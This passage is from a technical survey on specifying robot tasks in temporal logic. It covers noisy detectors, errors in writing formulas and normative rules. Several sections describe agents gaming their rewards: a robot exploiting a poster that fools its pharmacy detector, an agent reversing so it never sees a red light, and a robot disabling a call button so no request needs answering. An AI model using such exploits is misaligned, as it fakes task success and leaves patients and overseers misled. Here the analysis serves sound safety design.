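The method in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* works without a given labelling function. The agent receives images, a formula and the same rewards as in LTL2Action. A recogniser network assigns each proposition a probability from the image, and the agent uses the most probable proposition to progress the formula.

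To train the recogniser, the algorithm replays past episodes through a version of the formula's automaton that works with probabilities. If b(u′) is the probability that the automaton was in state u′ before an image, the probability of state u afterwards is

b_new(u) = Σ P(σ) b(u′),

where the sum covers every pair of a proposition σ and a state u′ from which σ leads to u. The resulting probabilities predict the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the recogniser to bring the prediction closer to the actual reward. If "pharmacy, then ward" earned its reward at the last image, the recogniser learns to favour "ward" there and "pharmacy" on some earlier image.

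Rewards can leave the labels ambiguous. For the task "visit the pharmacy and the ward in either order", a recogniser that swaps the two rooms predicts every reward correctly. Training one shared recogniser on 10,000 formulas removes much of this ambiguity, because a swap that fits one formula usually fails on another. The ambiguity would remain for propositions that always play the same role in the training formulas. If every formula that forbids the sterile room also forbids the isolation ward, the recogniser cannot learn to distinguish them from rewards, and the agent may enter the forbidden room when a new formula forbids only one of them.

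The table shows the average total reward, where 1 means the agent completed every task. The last column gives results for the earlier method of Kuo and colleagues, which also needs no labelling function.

| Environment and tasks | True labels | Learned labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, parallel sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
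| Grid, the same with longer sequences | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Plane, parallel sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Plane, more parallel sequences | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Plane, sequences with something to avoid | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Learned labels reduced performance only slightly in most of these tests. On the plane, all the agents failed at avoidance, including the one with the true labels. The recogniser was over 95% accurate there, so the difficulty was in learning to move safely.

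The method assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step. If propositions can overlap, the recogniser needs a class for every combination, which makes 1,024 classes for ten propositions. The experiments tested transfer only to new formulas, with the same kind of images as in training. A hospital with different doors would probably require more training, and someone who can tell whether the robot completed its task would have to provide the rewards. The recogniser learned faster on the avoidance tasks because violations brought a negative reward. Like Xu and Topcu's inference, it therefore learns from violations that a hospital could not allow.

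### One false report

Suppose a detector falsely reports "pharmacy" in 0.1% of steps, independently each time. Over 500 steps without a real visit, the probability of at least one false report is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

One false report that the robot has reached the pharmacy moves the delivery automaton from Start to Pharmacy visited, and no transition leads back. The robot then goes to the ward without medicine, and the automaton moves to Done. The risk of a false report is only about 5% for a robot that reaches the pharmacy after 50 steps, but it grows with the length of the trip, so the same detector does more harm in a larger building. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that an agent's estimate of its reward machine's state can quickly diverge from reality in this way. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) points out that the problem affects any method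 that uses a labelling function.

The effect of an error depends on the proposition. A false detection of "sterile room" moves the automaton to Violated, and the robot may abandon an errand it could have completed. A missed detection is worse, because the robot breaks the rule and the automaton does not record the violation.

A guarantee about the labelled trace is therefore not a guarantee about the world. If the labelled trace satisfies a formula and the true trace does not, at least one label must be wrong, so

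Pr(true trace satisfies φ) ≥ Pr(labelled trace satisfies φ) − Pr(at least one wrong label).

If a method guarantees a probability of 0.99 that the labelled trace satisfies the formula, and the chance of at least one wrong label is 0.39, the guarantee for the true trace falls to 0.60. The actual probability may be higher, since many errors are harmless, but only 0.60 is guaranteed. Keeping the loss to one percentage point over 500 steps requires a detector that makes at most about one error in 50,000 steps. G¬s must hold forever, so any constant rate of independent errors eventually reduces the bound to zero. A shield has the same limit, because it only keeps the robot out of places that the detector marks as sterile.

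### Whether an agent can exploit the errors

If the reward comes from an automaton that takes the detector's labels as input, a false "pharmacy" label produces the same reward as a correct one. If a poster with a green cross always triggers the pharmacy detector and is closer to the ward than the pharmacy is, the policy with the highest return may take the agent to the poster and then to the ward. The recorded success rate in training would be 100%, even though no medicine reached the ward.

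Random errors are harder to exploit, but an agent can wait for one. For a robot next to the ward, with the detector above and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for a false "pharmacy" and then stepping into the ward is worth about 0.09. If the pharmacy is 50 steps away, going there and back is worth about 0.38, so the robot makes the delivery. If it is 200 steps away, the trip is worth only about 0.06, even counting the chance of a false report on the way. With the same formula, detector and discount factor, a robot could therefore learn to make deliveries in a small hospital but wait outside the ward in a large one.

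Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, observed a related behaviour in trained agents. In one environment, an agent with a forward-facing camera had to drive along a road, pick up a package and return without running a red light. The agent that took the most probable label at each step learned to reverse through the crossing, which kept the light out of view. The light was probably not red, so the agent's labels recorded no violation. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the poster would be. The agent acted on a wrong estimate of whether it had broken the rule, but its training rewards came from the true labels, so it earned nothing for a false one.

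Penalizing uncertain detections can also lead an agent to avoid them. *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) adapts the restraining bolt, which rewards an agent for following someone else's rule, to noisy detectors. The bolt counts a proposition as true if its detector gives it a probability of at least 0.5. If that probability is 0.9 or less, the automaton tracking the rule still advances, but the agent receives a small penalty. In a 6 × 6 grid, one rule required the agent to visit exactly one of two corners. The reward for completing the rule was the same at either corner, but the detector for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent chose the top-right corner.

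The evidence is limited. The agents followed all four rules in the grid, which the researchers checked by inspecting the runs. In the video game Breakout, the agent never learned to play. The penalty also doesn't help when a detector is confidently wrong, such as when it gives the poster a probability of 0.99.

### Keeping a belief about the automaton's state

The agent can keep a probability for each automaton state, rather than committing to one, and choose its actions accordingly. The update that trained the recogniser above can compute these probabilities, but it treats each label as independent evidence. Li and colleagues show that this can cause large errors. An agent looking for gold gives a cell a 30% chance of containing some. If it digs there ten times, the update raises its belief that it has gold to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, although repeated digging reveals nothing new. In another test,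 an agent that had to clean a kitchen stayed outside, where it could not see which chores were already done. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the update counted that chance again at every step until the agent was almost certain that the kitchen was clean.

The update also cannot undo an earlier change in probability. Once the robot gives Pharmacy visited a probability of 0.65, Start cannot regain that share, because no transition leads to it. If the robot then finds its tray empty, it should conclude that it never collected the medicine, but the update cannot use this observation.

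Li and colleagues' best method trains a network to predict the reward machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings are related and that later evidence may overturn earlier labels. In all four test environments, it performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. But it is poorly suited to transfer because the network predicts the states of one particular machine. A new formula generally needs a new network, trained on examples that include the true states. The simpler updates can use a general detector. In the driving task, the vision-language model GPT-4o identified the colour of the agent's cell almost as usefully as a detector trained for that environment.

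### Calibrated and cautious labels

A belief is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. A detector is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 65% really occur 65% of the time. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, compute such probabilities with Bayes' rule. Their example is a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor signals coffee, the probability that there is any is

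(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

The remaining 35% comes from the many cells without coffee, each of which has a small chance of triggering the sensor. In a building ten times as large with the same two machines, coffee would be present only about 16% of the time when the sensor is triggered. A detector calibrated in one hospital may therefore be badly calibrated in another, even if the sensor works equally well in both.

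Parac and colleagues use these probabilities to infer a reward machine from noisy runs and to guide the agent as it learns. Their method performed about as well as methods with a handwritten machine, and better than a recurrent network without one. It assumes that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own sensor, and that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor could provide this information about episodes.

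A designer can also choose labels that err in the safe direction. For the delivery task F(p ∧ F w) ∧ G¬s, the detector would mark a room as sterile even on weak evidence, and report the pharmacy or ward only on very strong evidence. If it never misses a sterile room and never falsely reports a pharmacy or ward, every run that satisfies the formula according to the labels also satisfies it in reality. However, the robot may avoid harmless corridors, or stand in the pharmacy without the detector reporting it.

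Some formulas require guarding against both false and missed detections of the same place. "Visit the pharmacy and then never return", F(p ∧ X G¬p), requires certainty that the robot has been there and that it stays away afterwards. The designer can use two labels, "certainly in the pharmacy" for the visit and "possibly in the pharmacy" for the prohibition. Requiring two consecutive reports before the first label becomes true would cut the risk of recording a false visit over 500 steps from 39% to about 0.05%, but only if the errors are independent. It would not help with the poster, which triggers the detector every time.

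## Getting the formula right

If the formula is wrong, even a perfect detector does not help, and transfer copies the mistake into every later task. A designer can write the formula by hand, have a program translate it from ordinary language, or have one infer it from demonstrations, and each method produces its own kinds of error.

### Writing by hand

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL. Over two years they surveyed students from three runs of a university logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated between English and LTL, and from the second survey on they also judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. The table shows the share of wrong translations in the later surveys.

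| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. If a designer writes ¬s instead of G¬s, the robot only has to start outside the sterile room and may enter it at the next step.

Researchers also made another mistake. When asked to express "the red light is on in exactly one state", some participants wrote the equivalent of F(r ∧ X G¬r), apparently assuming that F refers to the first red state. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to dispense exactly one dose, and m means "the robot dispenses a dose". A robot that dispenses five doses and then stops satisfies F(m ∧ X G¬m), because no dose follows the fifth. The correct formula is ¬m U (m ∧ X G¬m), which also rules out earlier doses.

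These error rates may be higher than in practice, because participants worked without the tools that normally accompany LTL. Some of the English was also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point or that it switches from off to on, and 18 of the students' answers in 2021 were correct for a reading the researchers had not intended. On the other hand, the formulas were much shorter than most real specifications.

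Misplacing an "and" can make a task impossible. Suppose the robot should visit both the pharmacy and the ward, in either order. The correct formula is F p ∧ F w. If the designer writes F(p ∧ w) instead, the robot must be in both rooms at the same step. Since p ∧ w is false in either room, progression leaves the formula unchanged however often the robot visits them. Under LTL2Action's rewards, standing in the corridor forever is then an optimal policy, as it was for the original delivery task.

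A designer would probably notice a robot that never moves, but the mistake is harder to spot if the first hospital has a pharmacy counter inside a ward, where both propositions are true. Going to the counter satisfies F(p ∧ w) and takes the robot to both places, so the formula passes every test. The mistake appears only when someone copies the formula to a hospital where the pharmacy has its own room.

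### Judging what a formula permits

Reviewing a formula is also difficult. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL). STL has time bounds, like MITL, and its propositions compare measured quantities with thresholds, such as "speed is below 2". The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag. Each position came with a specification for one team's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

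Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Finding one doesn't show whether the specification also permits failure, which a safety review has to find out.

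Replacing the symbols with English words or a decision tree did not significantly improve the scores. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The participants were new to the game and had only brief training, so the scores do not predict how often an experienced safety engineer would miss a fault. But the scores undermine the assumption that a formula is easy to check simply because people can read it. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable in this way, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

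### Translating ordinary language

*NeuroSTAR* (2026), a paper on turning written requirements into formulas, describes three generations of translation methods. The first used classifiers to match sentences to a fixed library of patterns, the second trained models on pairs of sentences and formulas, and the third uses large language models. Lang2LTL, the system in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), belongs to the third. Earlier systems for robots needed retraining for every new environment, whereas Lang2LTL needed only a map with information about the places on it. It handled navigation commands in 21 cities, and a robot using it followed 52 commands in two indoor environments.

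In *RESTL* (AAAI 2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to translate English into STL, first on pairs of sentences and formulas and then by reinforcement learning. Four other models scored each formula it produced on whether it had the right propositions, whether its meaning in English resembled the original sentence, whether its length was close to that of the reference formula, and how many symbols it shared with that reference.

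On two test sets, the extra training raised accuracy from 50% to 68% and from 29% to 60%. Two of the errors that Fang and colleagues found in the model before this extra training show what can go wrong:

- The sentence said that a signal "remains" below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. The model wrote F[1,3] instead of G[1,3], so a single moment below 0.3 would be enough.
- The sentence said that a car should brake if its rear radar detects an obstacle while it is in reverse gear. The model left out the reverse gear, so a car driving forwards would have to brake whenever another car came close behind it.

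In a third example, the temperature had to rise above 30 °C at some point between the second and fourth hour. The model added a clause requiring it to stay above 30 °C throughout that period. Fang and colleagues classify this as redundancy, but the clause changes the requirement. The model also converted hours to minutes, which is harmless only if the rest of the system uses minutes. As *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out, most research on translation has used symbolic propositions and so avoided units and numerical thresholds.

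The accuracy figures compare the model's formulas with reference formulas token by token, which is a poor measure of whether they mean the same thing. For example, G¬s and ¬F s are equivalent even though they look different, and changing one letter in F[1,3] to get G[1,3] changes the meaning.

### Well-formed and correct

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. They count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula, and a program can check this equivalence exactly.

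Their own translator is small enough to run on a robot without a network connection. A classifier picks answers to questions such as "must the robot never go to a certain place?" and "which place?", and a program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, the classifier instead chooses the operators and propositions one level at a time. Every output is therefore a well-formed formula, but it can be the wrong formula. The table shows the share of correct translations.

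| Test set | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best fine-tuned local language model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands between numbered places | 80% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| Formula structures absent from the training data | 66% | 52% | 73% | 74% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 95% | 84% | 96% | 97% |

On the robot errands, the questions could produce an equivalent formula for 99.4% of the reference formulas. Almost all the errors therefore came from choosing a wrong formula when a correct one was available, and a syntax check would have caught none of them.

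Even 91% accuracy is low when every rule in a set has to be right. If a hospital translated ten rules at that accuracy and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were correct would be 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. The figures for the two large models each come from a single run. The reference formula also only approximates what a speaker meant. For example, a language model paraphrased the rover commands, and Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

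A sentence can also have more than one reasonable translation. An example is "stay out of the ward until you have been disinfected", with w for "in the ward" and c for "disinfected". The formula ¬w U c requires the robot to be disinfected eventually. The "weak until" version, (¬w U c) ∨ G¬w, also allows it to stay out of the ward forever. Schön and colleagues' library uses the ordinary "until" for such rules, while an older collection of patterns that they cite uses the weak one. Showing the formula to the user may not resolve the ambiguity, because half of the students in Greenman and colleagues' 2021 survey confused the two kinds of "until" when they translated formulas into English.

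### Inferring formulas from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do. Xu and Topcu's algorithm inferred formulas from runs labeled good or bad according to their rewards, whereas demonstrations usually provide only good runs. Many formulas fit the same good runs. If someone guides the robot to the pharmacy and then to the ward, that run satisfies F w, F p ∧ F w and F(p ∧ F w). It also satisfies "never enter the laundry", even if the demonstrator had no reason to go there.

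Bayesian inference keeps all these candidates and gives each a probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) × P(D | φ),

where D is the set of demonstrations. The prior P(φ) expresses what seems plausible beforehand, for instance that short formulas are more likely than long ones. The likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability that someone with formula φ in mind would give these demonstrations.

Suppose a run consists of visits to two different rooms out of four, so there are 12 possible runs, and the demonstrator picks at random among those that satisfy the formula. If N runs satisfy it, each has probability 1/N. With equal priors, demonstrations of "pharmacy, then ward" give these probabilities:

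| Formula | Runs that satisfy it | After one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| F w | 6 | 10% | under 1% |
| F p ∧ F w | 2 | 30% | 11% |
| F(p ∧ F w) | 1 | 60% | 89% |

The strictest formula becomes more probable because three visits in the same order would be a coincidence if the order did not matter. But this conclusion depends on how the demonstrator chooses a route. If the pharmacy is nearer, a person who doesn't care about the order will still go there first every time. The second and third formulas then have the same likelihood, and no number of demonstrations in that building can distinguish them. Favouring strict formulas can also produce false prohibitions, since "never enter the laundry" rules out some runs and so makes the observed ones more likely. The prior has to counteract this.

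The robot does not have to settle on one formula before it acts. It can choose the policy π that maximises

Σ P(φ | D) × Pr(π ⊨ φ),

the probability of satisfying the intended formula, given its current beliefs. Going to the pharmacy and then to the ward satisfies all three candidates, so here the uncertainty costs nothing. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that the laundry is off limits, a robot that plans only for the most probable formula may take a shortcut through it. A robot that maximises the sum takes a detour if one exists.

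Maximizing the sum can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the only way to the ward is through the laundry, and the robot assigns 99% probability to the task "reach the ward and never enter the laundry" and 1% to "reach the ward". The first task is impossible, so only the second can add to a plan's score. Staying put scores 0 and going through the laundry scores 0.01, so the robot enters a room that it believes to be forbidden. A designer can prevent this by treating every sufficiently probable prohibition as a separate constraint, or by making the robot ask.

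*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) tested a method of this kind with 27 participants, 15 in person and 12 remote, who taught a robot to set a table. With every participant, the robot made no mistakes in the test runs. However, the median similarity between its final belief and the true formula was only 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. A robot can thus perform a task correctly while its beliefs about the task are partly wrong, and those errors might affect its behaviour in another environment.

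### Checking a formula before reuse

Several automatic checks can find errors before anyone trains an agent. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) formalises driving scenarios with the help of STL Debugger, a tool that generates a signal satisfying a given formula. The user compares this example with what they had in mind and revises the formula if the two differ. The paper reports that the tool was useful even for people with a background in logic. For the rule about doses, the check would expose the mistake if the generated example contained two doses, but the faulty formula would look correct if it contained only one.

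A satisfiability check determines whether any trace satisfies the formula. F(p ∧ w) requires the robot to be in two rooms at once, but it passes the check because nothing in the logic rules that out. The designer has to add the constraint G¬(p ∧ w) for the check to find that the two formulas cannot both hold. Satisfiability can be hard to judge by eye. Greenman and colleagues describe one common wrong answer, (G red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of "until" it is true whenever the light is off at the first step.

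A vacuity check looks for formulas that hold for a trivial reason. For example, G(p → F w), "after every visit to the pharmacy, the robot reaches the ward", is true of a robot that never goes to the pharmacy. The boat race formula was likewise true of a boat that avoided every arrow. With F in place of G, a robot that starts in the corridor satisfies the formula immediately, because p is false there. For STL, *STLSat* (2026) cites a method that reduces vacuity and redundancy checks to satisfiability.

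Model checking searches all runs of a model for one that violates a property. The designer could state separately that no dose may follow another, G(m → X G¬m), and search for a run that satisfies the original formula but violates this one. The search would find a run with two doses. This automates the judgement that participants in Siu and colleagues' study found difficult. It works only if the second formula is right, and the same misunderstanding can affect both formulas.

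Checking a translation by translating it back has a similar weakness. When Schön and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase training sentences, they kept a paraphrase only if a separate call to the same model turned it back into an equivalent formula. Of 7,780 paraphrases, 7,488 passed. This check removes inconsistent translations, but an incorrect paraphrase can still pass if the model misinterprets a phrase the same way both times.

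### Asking the user

The user can supply information that none of these checks provides. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) learn finite-trace LTL formulas by asking the user whether particular runs are acceptable. The user can also give hints by answering questions in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. Their algorithm lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It then finds a trace that satisfies one of these formulas but not another and asks the user to label it, which eliminates at least one formula whatever the answer.

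In the example, every pickup must lead to a delivery before the next pickup. One candidate formula requires only that some delivery follows each pickup. The algorithm therefore shows the user a run with two pickups followed by a single delivery. The user rejects it, which eliminates the weaker candidate.

Roy and Huang tested the algorithm on 36 formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates and used no hints, it always found a formula equivalent to the right one on the traces that could occur. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when any trace was possible and 2.5 when an environment limited the traces.

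Choosing the traces carefully matters more than showing many of them. Another version of the algorithm compared its current formula with only three rivals per round and sometimes returned a wrong formula. Sixty random test runs exposed 3 of 135 such failures in the environments, and 300 runs exposed 21. The remaining wrong formulas disagreed with the right one on at most 0.2% of random runs.

The simulated user labelled every trace correctly, but Roy and Huang also tested wrong hints. When the algorithm used these to exclude candidates, it found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs, even if it compared all the remaining candidates. Real people can also mislabel a trace, and one wrong label would permanently eliminate the right formula. If someone mislabels 2% of traces, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers is about 28%. The algorithm also needs a limit on the formula's size,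 and it can't find a requirement that no formula expresses.

Even after the user has answered questions, two candidate formulas can agree in one environment and differ in the next. The reward machines inferred by Xu and colleagues had the same problem. In a simulated taxi task, F g ("reach the goal") and F(p ∧ F g) ("pick up the passenger, then reach the goal") were indistinguishable because the taxi could not complete a delivery without a pickup. Before reusing such a formula elsewhere, the designer should ask the user about runs that are possible only in the new environment.

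## What temporal logic leaves out of human values

Asking the user can reveal only requirements that a formula can express. Much of what people expect of a hospital robot can't be written in LTL, such as making up for its mistakes or treating similar patients alike. Researchers have worked around several of these limits, usually by adding to the formula, for example with a penalty or a second run for comparison.

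### After a rule is broken

Once the robot has entered the sterile room, G¬s is permanently false. Under the formula, a robot that then backs out and calls a cleaner is no better than one that stays for an hour. Philosophers call a duty that arises from breaking another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, to place an order. Laws contain such duties too. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites Article 20 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to take corrective action if the system does not comply.

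The obvious way to add a duty of repair does not work. Let r mean "the robot reports the entry", and consider

G¬s ∧ G(s → F r).

A run that never enters the sterile room automatically satisfies the second half of the formula, so the whole formula is equivalent to G¬s, "never enter the sterile room". Once a robot has entered, it gains nothing by reporting it, because the formula is already violated.

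Researchers disagree about whether LTL can express obligations. Guido Governatori argued in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) that LTL can describe how agents behave but may be unsuitable for stating what they ought to do. He constructed a paradox in which obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations interact. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that his argument defeats only one translation, which treats "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, still hold that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation. They use formulas only to describe when an agent has broken an obligation. This requires LTL to describe only behaviour, which Governatori accepts it can do.

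This is the idea behind normative restraining bolts, the method of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. The original restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues rewards an agent for satisfying a formula. The normative version has a separate formula for each violation and attaches a penalty to it. For the sterile room, with d for "the shift ends", a designer could write:

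| Violation | Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters the sterile room | F s | 10 |
| The robot enters and does not report it before the shift ends | F(s ∧ (¬r U d)) | 5 |

Leaving discounting aside, a robot that enters for a single step loses 10 if it reports the entry and 15 if it doesn't, so it still has a reason to report as long as it loses less than 5 by reporting. This method resets the automaton after each penalty, whereas an ordinary automaton would stay in its violation state forever. Every further step in the room brings another penalty of 10, so the robot also has a reason to leave. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan report that the method handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and temporal obligations in their case studies.

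The penalties have to be separate for this to work. Under a single flat penalty, the robot would lose the same amount with or without a report. An earlier method uses a reasoning program called a normative supervisor to check the agent's actions against a set of norms during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) names contrary-to-duty obligations as a limitation of that method and suggests grading penalties by how much of the rule set the agent breaks.

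A designer can also check whether a trained agent has a duty of repair. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a test in which researchers forced an agent to make a move that broke its primary obligation, then checked which obligations held from there. But in their framework, an agent's obligations follow from its rewards. For instance, a high reward at a checkpoint gives the agent a duty to make reaching it at least 70% likely. The test can therefore show that the rewards fail to create a duty of repair, but not which duties the agent ought to have.

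### Weighing one rule against another

Suppose a patient needs a defibrillator within 60 steps, and the only route that is short enough crosses the sterile room. With a for "the defibrillator arrives", the requirement is

F[0,60] a ∧ G¬s.

No run satisfies this formula, so a robot that crosses the room and saves the patient violates it, and so does a robot that stays at its docking station. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability has no reason to prefer one to the other.

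The designer can write an exception into the rule. The formula G(s → e), where e means "there is an emergency", allows the robot to enter the sterile room only in an emergency. This is the best answer when the designer foresees the conflict, since staff can read the exception and object to it, but it does not help with unforeseen conflicts.

A more general approach is to measure how badly a run violates a formula. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) use the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Without that discount, crossing the sterile room in 3 steps counts as 3, and parking there for 500 steps counts as 500. Under this measure, longer violations are worse. That is reasonable for a robot blocking a doorway, but in a sterile room, a robot that knocks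 over a tray of instruments on its way through does more harm than one that stands still for a minute.

Penalties can express any such judgement, but someone has to choose their sizes. With normative restraining bolts, designers originally did this by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead treat each norm as a separate objective and ask the designer only to rank the norms. An algorithm calculates penalties that enforce the ranking, and the paper proves that an optimal policy minimises violations in that order. The method also lets the designer update the norms, which previously required retraining.

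Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out a serious drawback of a strict ranking. Suppose "never collide with a patient" ranks above "deliver medicine on time". Any trip through the corridor carries some risk of a collision, perhaps one in a million, while staying at the docking station carries none, so the robot never leaves. Neufeld and colleagues therefore allow a large improvement on a lower norm to outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, and search for suitable penalties by training agents with different penalty values.

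They tested this in a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts and 55 food pellets. The environment is too large for a table of Q-values, so they used neural networks. They report that the agents learned difficult norms, including temporal and conflicting ones, and that relaxing the ranking improved performance overall.

Relaxing the ranking also brings back the weights that formulas were supposed to avoid. The designer must again decide how much extra collision risk a punctual delivery is worth, and there may be no right answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that representing values as utilities neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A hospital, for example, may have no common scale for privacy and speed. A ranking works without a common scale, but it can leave the robot at its docking station.

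### Obeying the letter

The rule "whenever a patient requests help, help eventually arrives" is

G(request → F help).

A robot can satisfy the formula by answering every request or by disabling the call button, because the formula requires nothing when there is no request. The vacuity check described earlier finds formulas that hold for such trivial reasons, but here the agent itself creates the trivial case. A night with a disabled button produces the same trace as a quiet night, so no LTL formula over these two propositions can distinguish them.

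Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found a related problem with the original restraining bolt. An agent counts as complying with a conditional norm when the condition is false, so a bolt that rewards compliance rewards the agent even while no norm is in force. The agent may then prolong its run to collect more of these rewards. Penalising violations removes this incentive, which is one reason normative restraining bolts use penalties instead.

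However, penalties alone do not remove the incentive to prevent requests. Suppose the robot answers nine out of ten requests and receives a penalty of 10 for each one it misses. Each request then reduces its reward by 1 on average, and the robot can avoid that loss by disabling the button. Rewarding each act of help creates the opposite problem, since the robot could get more reward by moving a patient's water out of reach and waiting for the call.

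The designer can forbid the robot to touch the button, but the robot may find other ways to prevent requests, such as staying where patients cannot see it. A better remedy is to change the condition from a request to a need, as in G(need → F help). Disabling the button then no longer satisfies the formula, because the patient still needs help. This change makes labelling harder, because needs are often more difficult to detect than button presses.

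People would condemn the robot with the disabled button because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but a trace contains only what happened. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) lists such counterfactuals among the things ethical judgement depends on, along with intentions, reasons and norms.

### Treating similar patients alike

Fairness also involves a comparison. A robot that brings every patient water within a minute treats similar patients alike, and so does a robot that takes an hour for every patient. If an LTL formula expressed the rule that similar patients must be treated alike, both the fast runs and the slow runs would have to satisfy it. But then a robot that is fast for some patients and slow for similar ones would also satisfy it, because each of its runs is either fast or slow. So no LTL formula can express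 the rule.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements that relate several runs, as *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) recounts. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) presented HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃) to LTL. If each run covers one patient's stay, c means "the patient's condition is urgent" and h means "the robot is helping", a simple version of the fairness rule is

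∀τ ∀τ′. G(c_τ ↔ c_τ′) → G(h_τ ↔ h_τ′).

For any two runs τ and τ′, if the patients' conditions are urgent at the same steps, the robot must help them at the same steps. This rule is too strict for a real hospital, where a single delay at a closed door could make the robot break it.

Plain LTL is enough if the two patients appear in the same run with separate labels. A standard technique called self-composition also handles formulas that use only "for all". As *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains, one puts two copies of the system side by side and states the rule as an ordinary LTL formula about the pair. For a floor plan with 50 positions, the pair has 2,500 combinations of positions. *CertiFair* (2022) uses the same idea to check neural networks for individual fairness. It joins two copies of the network and checks pairs of inputs, because no single input can show that a network is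 unfair.

Formulas that combine "for all" with "for some" are harder. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on them. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move through a burning grid. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire there. The formula begins ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, meaning that for every path of the firefighter there must be a suitable path for the medic. The method replaces "there must be" with a learned function, so the medic's policy depends on the firefighter's path.

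The reward is a robustness value, which measures how far the runs are from breaking or satisfying the formula. For the distance rule, the robustness value is 3 minus the distance, taken at the step where this is lowest. Distances of 1, 2 and 1 give a value of 1, and distances of 1, 4 and 1 give −1.

Another test required two agents to reach their goals without colliding. The table shows the average number of steps on four maps, with the average number of collisions after the slash. All three methods used the same basic learning algorithm.

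| Map | Hand-written reward | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 / 0.19 | 17.4 / 0 | 7.6 / 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 / 0.28 | 75.2 / 0 | 11.9 / 0.53 |
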